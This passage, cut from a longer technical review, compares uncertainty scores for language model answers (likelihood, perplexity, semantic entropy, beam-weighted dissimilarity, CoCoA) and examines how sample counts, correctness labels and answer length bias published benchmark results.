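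$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{5}{6} - \frac{1}{3(M+1)}$$

The formula gives 0.803 for ten samples, 0.817 for twenty and 0.830 for a hundred. The loss of 0.030 at ten samples is about as large as likelihood's average lead over plain semantic entropy in Aichberger and colleagues' tests, so sampling noise alone could produce a lead of that size. The predicted gain from ten samples to twenty is only 0.014, which is easy to miss and fits Kuhn and colleagues' report of no significant improvement beyond ten.

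### When every sample is the same

Some sampling scores don't fall to zero when the samples agree. If all ten samples are the same string as the greedy answer, the estimate of predictive entropy is that string's negative log-likelihood, which is the MSP score. The LM-Polygraph version of semantic entropy behaves the same way, because the single group has all the weight and its score is its negative log-probability. Farquhar and colleagues' version rescales the group probabilities to sum to one, so a single group has a probability of 1 and the entropy is zero.

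This probably explains some of the closest matches in Fadeeva and colleagues' results. On the instruction-tuned Gemma, MSP and semantic entropy both have a PRR of 0.254 on CommonsenseQA and 0.252 on ARC-Challenge. On the instruction-tuned Qwen, both have 0.174 on CommonsenseQA. Scores that measured different things would be unlikely to agree to three decimals. A consistency score computed from the same kind of samples reached only 0.024 and 0.070 on those two datasets with Gemma, as expected if most of the samples were identical and most questions therefore had tied scores.

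The formula for semantic entropy in that study uses only the share of samples in each group, so it would give zero whenever all ten agree. Such a score could hardly have matched MSP on these questions, so the study's code almost certainly used likelihoods. On questions like these, semantic entropy matches likelihood because it reduces to likelihood, but it requires ten extra generations.

### How many samples an entropy needs

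Aichberger and colleagues compare the number of samples needed to estimate two quantities, the highest log-probability of any string and the entropy. Let $\epsilon$ be the error allowed, in nats, and $\delta$ the chance of exceeding it. For the highest log-probability, it is enough to draw

$$M \ge \frac{1}{Q_\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples, where $Q_\epsilon$ is the chance that one sample is a string within $\epsilon$ of the top log-probability. For the entropy, it is enough to draw

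$$M \ge \frac{(b-a)^2\,C^2}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest log-probabilities of any string. $C$ is the largest ratio of a string's probability under the model to its probability under the sampling method, and it equals 1 when the samples come from the model at temperature 1.

In the Paris example, with an allowed error of 0.1 nats and a 5% chance of failure, five samples are enough to find the maximum, because only "Paris" is within 0.1 nats of the highest log-probability and $Q_\epsilon$ is therefore 0.60. The log-probabilities span 1.39 nats, so the entropy bound is 355 samples. A real model gives some strings extremely low probabilities. If the log-probabilities span 20 nats, the bound rises to about 74,000 samples.

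These numbers exaggerate the difficulty because the entropy bound covers the worst distribution with the given range, and most distributions need fewer samples. Given the spread of log-probabilities in the Paris example, about 115 samples would be enough to estimate the entropy to within 0.1 nats. Ten samples leave a standard error of 0.17 nats on an entropy of 0.94. That is still a lot of noise for ranking questions, but an uncertainty score can rank most pairs correctly without being accurate to 0.1 nats.

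The bounds also assume that samples are independent, that log-probabilities have a floor, and that the sampling method can produce every string the model can. Cutting off the least likely tokens, as Farquhar and colleagues did, breaks the last assumption and makes $C$ infinite. A low temperature makes $C$ large. At a temperature of 0.5, "Lyon" has a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.15, so $C$ is about 5 and the bound on the number of samples is about 25 times larger. But a low temperature also makes the maximum easier to find, because the top string comes up more often. The theorem does not cover greedy decoding, which draws no samples.

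The researchers also tested entropy estimates in the simulation they had used to check greedy decoding. Its artificial next-token distributions had vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens. With 20 tokens, there are 160,000 possible four-token strings, few enough for a computer to list in full. The entropy estimates varied widely with few samples, and the variation grew with vocabulary size and string length. The paper is inconsistent about temperature, since lowering it increases the variance according to the text, but reduces the variance and adds bias according to a figure caption.

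The simulation's settings favour likelihood. With 20 tokens, two get about 42% of the probability each on average at every step, and the other eighteen share the remaining 15%. A model's distribution might look like this on a hard question, but on an easy one nearly all the probability is on one string, and the entropy is then easy to estimate. The simulation therefore describes the hard questions in a test set better than the easy ones.

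### Duplicates and beam search

Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from the base version of Gemma 3 4B and counted how many repeated an earlier answer. Between 30% and 50% of answers with two to four tokens were duplicates, compared with about 17% of answers with eight or more tokens.

A score based on frequencies uses duplicate samples to estimate how probable an answer is. But the model already computed that probability when it first generated the string, so each duplicate takes another full generation and gives only a rougher estimate of a known number.

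The researchers therefore replaced the samples with beam search, which returns $M$ different strings $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(M)}$ along with their probabilities. Their simplest score, dissimilarity, measures how far these strings differ in meaning from the answer $y^*$ that the model gave:

$$U(y^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\left(1 - s(b^{(i)}, y^*)\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{P(b^{(i)} \mid x)}{\sum_{j} P(b^{(j)} \mid x)}$$

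The similarity $s$ is an entailment model's probability that one answer follows from the other. The sampled version of dissimilarity weights every sample equally.

The beam weights are rescaled to sum to one, so the score can mislead when the beams hold only a small part of the model's probability. One of the paper's examples asks who plays Charlie in the *Santa Clause* films. The model answers "Tim Allen", who plays Charlie's father. That string has probability 0.318, and the ten beams together hold 0.396. Spelling variants of "Tim Allen" account for 0.330, so they have 83% of the weight after rescaling. With an ideal entailment model, the uncertainty would be only 0.17, even though the answer is wrong and has only a third of the language model's probability. The actual score was 0.313, against 0.427 for the sampled version. The right answer, Eric Lloyd, was the tenth beam, with probability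 0.004.

The paper gives a condition under which beams estimate dissimilarity more accurately than $M$ samples do. The beams must hold a share $m$ of the model's probability with

$$m > 1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$$

which is 0.842 for ten beams. In Fadeeva and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, 22.7% of questions met it. The rate was about 41% for the shortest answers, 34% for three tokens, 13% for four, 8% for five and 2% for the longest. The paper describes the condition as frequently satisfied, which is generous for fewer than a quarter of the questions.

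The proof also has a gap. The expected squared error of sampling is $\sigma^2/M$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the dissimilarity between a random answer and $y^*$. The proof replaces $\sigma^2$ with its largest possible value, 1/4, so it doesn't establish that beams are more accurate when the variance is smaller. Suppose ten beams hold 85% of the probability and all agree with $y^*$, while all other answers disagree with it. The true dissimilarity is 0.15 and the beam estimate is 0, so its squared error is 0.0225. Ten samples have an expected squared error of 0.0128, so they are more accurate even though the condition holds.

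A lower limit on the variance gives a condition that does hold for every distribution. If $g$ is the difference between the average dissimilarity inside and outside the beams, the variance is at least $m(1-m)g^2$, and the squared error of the beams is $(1-m)^2g^2$. Beams are therefore at least as accurate as sampling whenever $m \ge M/(M+1)$, which is 0.909 for $M = 10$. Fewer questions would meet this condition than met the published one.

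The experiments matter more than the theorem, because beams did better than samples far more often than the theorem's condition held. Averaged over the six question sets, beams raised the PRR of the dissimilarity score on all six models, by 0.001 to 0.046. The gain was clearest for short answers and became negligible at about seven tokens, where duplicates are less common. Beams also needed fewer candidates. On TriviaQA, the score levelled off at around five beams, while the sampled version was still improving slowly and never caught up. On 500-question subsets of TriviaQA and CoQA with two base models, beams beat sampling at each of the six sampling temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7.

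Beams seem to help largely by providing ten different strings to compare with the answer. On the same subsets, giving all ten beams equal weight, which discards their probabilities, lowered PRR by 0.006 to 0.032 in three of the four comparisons and raised it by 0.045 in the other. If beams helped mainly by estimating probabilities accurately, PRR should have fallen much more.

### Scores that beat likelihood

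The next table gives PRR values from Fadeeva and colleagues' comparison on six question sets, for MSP and five scores that beat it on average. Mean token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the answer's tokens. CoCoA combines likelihood with dissimilarity.

| Model | MSP | Mean token entropy | Dissimilarity, samples | Dissimilarity, beams | CoCoA, samples | CoCoA, beams |
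|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.410 | 0.422 | 0.505 | 0.543 | 0.505 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruction-tuned | 0.344 | 0.364 | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.404 | 0.426 |
| Gemma 3 4B base | 0.471 | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.615 |
| Gemma 3 4B instruction-tuned | 0.292 | 0.317 | 0.206 | 0.252 | 0.314 | 0.345 |
| Qwen 3 8B base | 0.376 | 0.407 | 0.477 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Qwen 3 8B instruction-tuned | 0.289 | 0.297 | 0.327 | 0.355 | 0.334 | 0.347 |
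| Average | 0.364 | 0.381 | 0.421 | 0.449 | 0.434 | 0.455 |

Mean token entropy has the smallest gain, 0.005 to 0.031, but it adds almost no compute because it needs only one generation and no entailment model. It is harder to use with commercial services than likelihood because it needs the whole next-token distribution at every step, while likelihood needs only the probability of the chosen token.

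Beam-weighted dissimilarity beats MSP by 0.102 to 0.179 on the base models. These gains are large. On the Gemma base model, 0.179 corresponds to a rise in AUROC from 0.763 to 0.848. On the instruction-tuned models, it beats MSP by 0.073 on Llama and 0.066 on Qwen but trails it by 0.040 on Gemma. The Qwen gain is uncertain because the published error margins on the Qwen averages are about 0.06.

The instruction-tuned Gemma also shows that the effect of beams can be irregular. Beams raised dissimilarity's result from 0.024 to 0.218 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.068 to 0.273 on HotpotQA, two datasets where the score had been almost uninformative with samples. On TriviaQA, beams lowered it from 0.549 to 0.413, below MSP's 0.442. The paper doesn't explain the drop.

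Generating ten beams takes about as much compute as generating ten samples. Computing dissimilarity then takes only ten entailment calls, one for each candidate. If five beams are enough, as they seem to be on TriviaQA, the whole process takes half the compute.

CoCoA comes from a 2025 paper by Vashurin, Goloburda and other researchers. Its score is the product of the negative log-likelihood and the dissimilarity:

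$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}(y^*) = -\log P(y^* \mid x)\,\cdot\, U(y^*)$$

The product can correct a ranking that likelihood gets wrong. For example, if "1867" has probability 0.70 and no other wording, while "Paris" has probability 0.60 but its meaning has 0.85 across all its wordings, likelihood ranks "1867" as more certain. With ideal similarities, the dissimilarities are 0.30 for "1867" and 0.15 for "Paris". The CoCoA scores are then 0.107 and 0.077, which correctly rank "Paris" as more certain.

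When all the samples agree, an ideal entailment model would give a dissimilarity of zero, so the product would be zero whatever the likelihood. In practice, entailment models almost never return exactly 1, so the dissimilarity is a small positive number and the likelihood can still separate questions whose samples all agree. Beam search avoids the problem because it always includes alternative strings.

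CoCoA is more reliable than dissimilarity alone. It beats MSP on all six models, by 0.022 to 0.116 with samples and by 0.053 to 0.144 with beams, including on the instruction-tuned Gemma, where dissimilarity alone does worse than MSP. Adding the likelihood takes no extra compute, so CoCoA needs only as much as dissimilarity.

The hybrid especially suits systems that already use beam search to write their answers, because the search has already produced the candidates and only the entailment calls add computation. When Fadeeva and colleagues scored the top beam instead of the greedy answer, CoCoA with beams beat MSP by 0.069 to 0.078 on the base models and by 0.116 to 0.255 on the instruction-tuned ones. The gains on the instruction-tuned models are so large partly because MSP did so badly on those answers.

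Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, do without the entailment model. They approximate predictive entropy from the probabilities of the $K$ most likely responses, choosing $K$ adaptively to leave out low-confidence responses. Their method requires one beam search, and they report that it beat methods that need more computation on three sets of free-form questions with several models.

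In the Paris example, three strings hold all the probability, so the three most likely responses would give the exact entropy, 0.94 nats, without sampling noise. The preprint *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) acknowledges that its method ignores meaning, as predictive entropy does, and that beam search may produce responses with too little variety. If a score that ignores meaning can beat scores that use it, noise in the sampled scores is a likely reason.

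### What the better scores add

Dissimilarity has the advantages of scoring the answer the model actually gave, as likelihood does, and pooling the probability of different wordings of the same answer, as semantic entropy does.

When asked which currency Cyprus uses, for example, the Gemma base model gives "Euro" a probability of 0.439, "euro" 0.201, and "Euros", "euros" and "EURO" a combined 0.028. The most likely string has a likelihood of 0.44, but pooling the variants gives their shared meaning a probability of at least 0.67. Most of the increase comes from the lowercase "euro".

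The same example shows why it matters which answer the score refers to. According to the paper, the model's greedy answer was "Cyprus pound", while all ten samples were some form of "euro". Semantic entropy would be close to zero, because the samples agree with one another. The sampled dissimilarity was 0.976, because they disagree with the answer. Likelihood would also have flagged it, since "Cyprus pound" has a probability of only 0.091. (The printed probabilities don't fit that greedy answer, because "Euro" alone has more than all the answers that aren't a form of "euro" put together. Something in the example may be misprinted.)

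The degree matrix gives a cleaner test because it uses the same kind of samples and the same entailment model as dissimilarity, but compares the samples only with one another, not with the answer given. On the Gemma base model, its PRR averaged 0.469, almost the same as MSP's 0.471, while dissimilarity reached 0.630. On average, then, comparing meanings improved on likelihood only when the comparison included the answer itself.

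Pooling can't be the whole explanation. On the two multiple-choice sets, the model is told to copy the text of an option, so there should be few wordings to pool, yet beam-weighted dissimilarity beat MSP by 0.084 and 0.056 with the Gemma base model. The largest gain for that model was on HotpotQA, from 0.274 to 0.611. Dividing the log-likelihood by length was enough to raise the score to 0.527 there, so most of that gain probably came from accounting for length rather than meaning.

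Part of the gain may also come from a bias that the entailment model shares with AlignScore, the model that graded the answers. Both are trained to judge whether two texts agree. If both tend to give low scores to oddly phrased answers, dissimilarity would predict the grade better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Replacing the entailment model with a different kind of similarity model reduced the score of beam-weighted dissimilarity on the Gemma base model from 0.650 to 0.598. That is still far above MSP, so a shared bias probably explains only part of the gain.

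### How much of the match is poor estimation

Removing the sampling noise can bring scores like semantic entropy up to the level of likelihood, but there is little sign that it takes them much further. On the Gemma base model, beams raised semantic entropy to 0.472, level with MSP, though part of that rise may come from a change of formula. The degree matrix barely changed, from 0.469 to 0.467, and another score that doesn't refer to a particular answer fell from 0.386 to 0.372. This suggests that poor estimation isn't the only thing limiting semantic entropy.

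Averaged over the six models, the sampled version of dissimilarity beats MSP by 0.057, and switching to beams adds another 0.028. Ten noisy samples therefore give roughly two-thirds of the total gain, and better candidates give the rest. The share from beams varies a lot between models, from almost nothing on the Qwen base model to about half on the instruction-tuned Llama.

So accounting for meaning can help on short answers, but semantic entropy does it poorly. It gains by combining different wordings of the same answer, which likelihood can't do, but loses about as much by ignoring the answer given and relying on ten samples. When the samples are all the same, there is nothing to combine and the two scores coincide. The evidence for this account comes mostly from one research group and from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people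 use, gained only 0.033 on average from beam-weighted dissimilarity, compared with 0.138 for the base models.

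## How correctness labels and answer length affect the comparison

Every AUROC and PRR depends on a label or grade for each answer's correctness. Researchers can't grade thousands of answers by hand for each experiment, so they use an automatic rule, which makes mistakes. Mistakes unrelated to the uncertainty scores only make differences between the scores harder to detect. But some common rules penalise extra words, and likelihood also falls with every extra token, so these rules' mistakes can bias the results for likelihood.

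### Ways of marking an answer

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is the same string as the reference. This suits multiple-choice letters and numbers, but it rejects "eight" when the reference is "8". For code or mathematics, a program can sometimes verify the answer. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) recommends such tasks because their correctness labels need no approximation.

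Word-overlap rules are more forgiving. Let $P$ be the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest word sequence it shares with the reference answer. The lexical-similarity score also uses this shared sequence. Researchers then pick a cut-off and count every answer that scores above it as correct.

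When references are short, the $F_1$ cut-off for correctness also limits answer length. If the reference is a single word and an answer of $n$ words contains it, then precision is $P = 1/n$, recall is $R = 1$ and $F_1 = 2/(n+1)$. Such an answer counts as correct only if it has at most two words under Aichberger and colleagues' cut-off of 0.5, or at most five under a cut-off of 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers grade tests of this kind, gives examples of both errors. One model, asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, replies with a twelve-word sentence that ends in the right year, 1813. Its F1 is 0.15, so the rule marks it wrong. Another model answers "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes". Its F1 is 0.5, so it counts as correct at a cut-off of 0.3.

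Alignment models such as AlignScore, which Fadeeva and colleagues chose, compare meaning instead of words. A language model can also be used to judge whether an answer is right, given the question and the reference. Both methods take more compute than counting shared words.

### The same answers under two labels

In Aichberger and colleagues' results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, likelihood's lead over the best sampling score on short answers depended on the correctness label. The lead was 0.020 AUROC and significant under F1, but 0.007 and not significant under the Llama judge.

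The other models show a similar pattern. Across all six models, likelihood's average lead over the best sampling score was 0.013 under F1 and 0.005 under the judge. Its lead over plain semantic entropy fell from 0.031 to 0.019.

The models' measured accuracy also depends on the correctness label. After discarding the 20% of answers with the lowest likelihood, Aichberger and colleagues found the 8B base model right on 68% of the rest by F1, 78% by the judge and 72% by a second version of the judge. F1 and the first judge must therefore have labeled at least 10% of those answers differently, and the two judges at least 5%.

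Some narrowing of the gap is what random mistakes would produce. Let $q_1$ be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $q_0$ the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Suppose the labelling errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, once we know whether an answer is right. A pair that the label treats as one right and one wrong answer is then correctly labelled with probability $q_1 q_0$ and exactly backwards with probability $(1-q_1)(1-q_0)$. Otherwise both answers are of the same kind, and the score orders them as the label expects half the time. Adding these cases up gives

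$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac12 = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac12\right)$$

If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.76 become 0.74 and 0.71. The order survives, but the gap shrinks.

Likelihood's average AUROC over the six models fell from 0.826 under F1 to 0.720 under the judge, which cuts its distance from 0.5 by a third. If the judge were a noisier version of the F1 label, likelihood's lead of 0.013 under F1 would shrink to about 0.009 under the judge. The actual lead was 0.005. The judge may therefore have removed an advantage that F1 gave likelihood, but a difference of 0.004 is too small to be sure.

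### When the label and the score both depend on length

The formula fails if the label's mistakes are related to the score. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 wrong and 60 right. Six of the right answers are wordy, and the other 94 answers are short. Likelihood correctly orders 75% of the pairs that contain a short right answer and a wrong answer, but it ranks the six wordy answers as the most uncertain because they have the most tokens. A consistency score ignores length and correctly orders 70% of all pairs that contain a right answer and a wrong answer.

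| Label | Likelihood | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.675 | 0.700 |
| Word overlap, which marks the six wordy answers wrong | 0.783 | 0.674 |

Six wrong labels in a hundred are enough to reverse the ranking and put likelihood ahead by 0.11, because the overlap label counts likelihood's mistakes on wordy answers as successes.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in real data in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They ran four instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models answered by greedy decoding, with a prompt to write a single brief but complete sentence. They kept the answers and the eight kinds of uncertainty score fixed and changed only the correctness labels. To check the labels, four people each graded the same 450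 answers from one of the models, Qwen2.5 7B.

The next table gives Cohen's kappa between each label and the four human graders. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last two columns are rank correlations over the whole experiment. A positive number in the last column means that answers with higher likelihoods were more often marked right.

| Label | Agreement with people | Correlation with answer length | Correlation with likelihood |
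|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| F1 without word order, cut-off 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| ROUGE-L recall, cut-off 1 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore, cut-off 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Language model as judge | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The human graders agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, so AlignScore and the judge agreed with them about as well as another person would. The F1 labels did badly because a full sentence contains many words that a short reference lacks. ROUGE-L recall doesn't penalise length because it counts only the reference's words, but a model can be marked correct by listing several candidate answers.

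Likelihood had a rank correlation of 0.9 with answer length, and longer answers were scored as more uncertain. It correlated strongly with the ROUGE-L F1 labels but only at 0.1 with the judge's labels, which suggests that most of its correlation with F1 came from length. Semantic entropy with length-normalised likelihoods changed far less, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 under ROUGE-L F1 and 0.3 under the judge. Plain semantic entropy also reached only 0.1 under the judge.

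Santilli and colleagues suggest that this bias may explain why likelihood ranked so high in the first LM-Polygraph paper (2023), which used ROUGE-L among its labels. The bias is smaller for short answers than in their experiment, which used sentences. Sentences vary in length far more than names and dates do, and they are much longer than the references. If a one-word answer and a two-word answer both contain a one-word reference, both are labelled correct at a cut-off of 0.5.

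### How well length alone detects wrong answers

Likelihood's bias against longer answers would matter less if longer answers really were wrong more often. *The Illusion of Progress* measured this by using the number of tokens in an answer as its uncertainty score. It tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, with the SQuAD passages left out. Every prompt asked for an answer as brief as possible, and half the runs also included five solved examples. The correctness labels came from either ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 or GPT-4o mini as judge. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three question sets.

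| Model and prompt | Label | Length alone | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | ROUGE-L | 0.790 | 0.715 | 0.751 |
| | judge | 0.643 | 0.725 | 0.760 |
| Llama, five examples | ROUGE-L | 0.692 | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| | judge | 0.671 | 0.784 | 0.773 |
| Mistral, no examples | ROUGE-L | 0.908 | 0.737 | 0.782 |
| | judge | 0.644 | 0.570 | 0.712 |
| Mistral, five examples | ROUGE-L | 0.865 | 0.777 | 0.750 |
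| | judge | 0.693 | 0.635 | 0.732 |

With ROUGE-L correctness labels, token count beat semantic entropy in three of the four settings. It scored 0.908 for Mistral prompted without examples, mostly because the label depended largely on answer length. ROUGE-L labeled 29% of that model's TriviaQA answers correct, compared with 65% for the judge.

With the judge's labels, length alone still scored 0.64 to 0.69, so wrong answers do tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent and that one early error leads to others. Refusals may also contribute, because the judge's labels count them as wrong and "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is longer than a name. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when given examples, while Mistral refused only 117. Length predicted errors about equally well for both models,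 so refusals can't be the whole explanation.

Likelihood can therefore gain from length in two ways. First, wrong answers tend to be longer. This gain would survive perfect grading, although it might vanish under a different prompt. In Santilli and colleagues' experiment, where every answer was a full sentence, length ranked last among the scores when the judge graded correctness. Second, the correctness label can penalise right answers for being wordy. This gain would disappear under perfect grading.

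The ranking of perplexity and semantic entropy also depends on the correctness label. On Mistral with examples, perplexity was ahead by 0.027 under ROUGE-L but behind by 0.097 under the judge. On Llama with examples, perplexity led by 0.041 under ROUGE-L and by 0.011 under the judge. The paper's most quoted result is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC when the judge replaces ROUGE-L, for Mistral on NQ-Open without examples. AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a 31% drop relative to the starting value and 45.9% only when divided by the final value.

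The paper's human study is weaker evidence than Santilli and colleagues' because of how it chose the answers. According to an appendix, ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed on all 200 answers. But the paper reports that both labels marked 95.7% of the truly wrong answers as wrong, which is impossible if they always disagree, so either the sample or the table must differ from the description.

### Noise in the judges

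Using a language model as the judge largely removes the length bias, but its verdicts depend on the prompt, the choice of model and chance. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04, which is larger than most of the gaps between likelihood and semantic entropy. Both scores are evaluated against the same labels, so part of the noise cancels when we compare them, but the paper's formula for biased labels shows that the rest can favour one score over another. Averaging the AUROCs computed separately with four different judges roughly halves the standard deviation.

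They then tested how much a researcher could gain by choosing the label. For each of fourteen scores, they counted how often it finished in the top three across question-answering settings, first using an average over judges and then using whichever label suited that score best.

| Score | Averaged judges | Most favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy likelihood | 38% | 69% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
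| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Greedy likelihood gained more from a favourable label than either version of semantic entropy. Under the averaged judges, it ranked in the top three less often than length-normalised semantic entropy and only slightly more often than length alone. This result deserves some weight because it is unfavourable to a score that three of the four researchers, including Aichberger, had proposed. The methods could still be nearly tied, since a difference of 0.001 can decide a place in the top three.

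A judge model can also make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model both to judge answers and to produce uncertainty scores can make the scores look better than they are. In Aichberger and colleagues' experiment, the 70-billion-parameter Llama judged answers from Llama models, including models of its own size. The judge receives the reference answer, which reduces this problem.

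The choice of correctness label can also reverse rankings outside question answering. *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares four uncertainty scores on 23,254 predictions by models that read both images and text. On one hospital dataset, the LogTokU score had an AUROC 0.061 higher than the Self-Certainty score when a language model judged correctness, but 0.072 lower when an automatic matching rule did.

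### Perplexity as a stand-in for likelihood

Using perplexity as the only single-answer baseline avoids directly penalizing longer answers, but it also loses information. Suppose one answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, and another has a single token with probability 0.8. The second answer looks safer by likelihood (0.8 versus 0.5), but the first looks safer by perplexity (1.19 versus 1.25, where lower is better). Perplexity averages the doubtful token with the three certain ones, even though the doubtful token may be the one that states the fact.

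Aichberger and colleagues found that, on short answers, dividing the greedy answer's log-likelihood by its length lowered AUROC in all twelve settings, by 0.004 to 0.015. The average loss was 0.011 under F1 and 0.006 under the judge, about as large as likelihood's lead over the best sampling score. When perplexity replaces likelihood, it averages 0.815 against 0.813 for the best sampling score under F1, and 0.713 against 0.714 under the judge. A study that used only perplexity would therefore have found a tie instead of a small lead for likelihood.

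Length normalisation doesn't always hurt. It nearly doubled PRR on HotpotQA in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests of the Gemma base model. Part of likelihood's advantage over perplexity under F1 may come from F1's length bias. The likelihood of a sampled answer is a weaker substitute, as the decoding tests on TriviaQA showed.

### Prompts that force brevity

Solved examples in the prompt make the labels more reliable, because the model copies the format of the reference answers. On TriviaQA, they reduced the gap between accuracy under ROUGE-L and under the judge from 36 percentage points to 16 for Mistral, and from 12 to 6 for Llama. An instruction to be brief wasn't enough by itself, and *The Illusion of Progress* reports that the models often ignored it.

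The examples also help perplexity, the single-answer score. Under the judge, they raised Llama's perplexity AUROC by 0.059 and its semantic entropy AUROC by only 0.013, so perplexity went from 0.035 behind semantic entropy to 0.011 ahead. On Mistral, perplexity also gained more than semantic entropy but remained well behind. The match on short answers therefore seems to depend partly on a prompt that fixes the format. Without one, the evidence favours semantic entropy.

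Nobody has run that test with greedy likelihood. Greedy likelihood could do better than perplexity because it doesn't dilute the effect of low-probability tokens by averaging, or worse because it falls as answers get longer.

### The short-answer result under better labels

Likelihood and semantic entropy perform about equally well even when correctness isn't judged by word overlap. Likelihood kept a small lead under Aichberger and colleagues' judge, and Fadeeva and colleagues found a near-tie when they measured correctness with AlignScore, which is nearly unrelated to answer length. The claim that likelihood beats the sampling scores is much less certain, because more than half of its lead over the best of them disappears when the judge replaces F1.

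Neither comparison used human grades, and the evidence that judges and AlignScore agree with people comes from full sentences written by one small model. Agreement should be at least as good on phrase-length answers, because there is less text to misread, but disputes over how specific an answer must be would remain. Aichberger and colleagues reported no length-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of likelihood's performance on short answers comes from the model's probabilities and how much from answer length.

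## Longer answers and answers that follow a chain of reasoning

The likelihood of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. When the answer is a name or a number, nearly every token is part of the fact in question. A full sentence also includes words the model could have chosen differently, and a chain of reasoning can add hundreds of tokens before the final answer. In both cases, the likelihood no longer measures the chance that the answer is right.

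### How wording outweighs the fact

Suppose a 40-token sentence has one token that states the fact and 39 that only phrase it. If each token has probability 0.9, the sentence's negative log-likelihood is 4.21 nats. If the model is unsure of the fact and gives that token 0.3, the score rises by ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.10 nats. If the model is sure of the fact but phrases it a little unusually, so that the other 39 tokens average 0.8, the score rises by 39 × ln(0.9/0.8), or 4.59 nats. The sentence whose fact the model is sure of therefore gets a much higher uncertainty score. A fall in the average from 0.9 to 0.875 would be enough to raise the score by about as much as the doubt about the fact does.

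In a four-token answer, the doubtful fact still adds 1.10 nats, but the unusual phrasing of the other three tokens adds only 0.35, so the fact now has a larger effect than the phrasing.

The noise grows with the number of wording tokens. Assume that the factual token always has probability 0.9 in right answers and 0.3 in wrong ones, and that the negative log-probability of each wording token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. If the sum over $n$ wording tokens is roughly normal, then

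$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{1.10}{0.3\sqrt{2n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives 0.93 for three wording tokens, 0.79 for ten, 0.66 for 39 and 0.58 for 150. The fact is equally informative in every case.

Likelihood can do better or worse than this on real sentences. Unusual tokens tend to occur together in a sentence, which adds more noise than independent tokens would. But a model that is unsure of a fact may also be less sure of the words around it, in which case the probabilities of those words also reflect its uncertainty about the fact.

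### What dividing by length repairs

Perplexity removes the penalty for length, but it doesn't separate the fact from the wording. Two 40-token sentences keep the same order when their log-likelihoods are divided by 40, so the sentence with the safe fact and unusual phrasing still looks worse. Averaging also makes the score less sensitive to the factual token. If every token starts at probability 0.9 and the factual token falls to 0.3, perplexity rises from 1.11 to 1.46 in a four-token answer but only from 1.11 to 1.14 in a 40-token sentence.

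One possible remedy is to give more weight to the tokens that matter. TokenSAR, a score in Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark, weights each token's negative log-probability by how much removing that token changes the text's meaning. This made almost no difference, as TokenSAR's PRR stayed within 0.01 of perplexity's across seven ranges of output length.

Claim-conditioned probability, which counts only the alternative tokens that change the meaning, did better than MSP. Its PRR was 0.12 higher for outputs of 139 to 210 characters and 0.10 higher for longer ones. This fits the idea that likelihood does worse partly because it is affected by wording.

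### Results by output length

The next table extends Vashurin and colleagues' results by output length (in characters) to longer outputs. The PRR values again pool both base models and all tasks, and each length range contains about the same number of outputs.

| Characters | MSP | Perplexity | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
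| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
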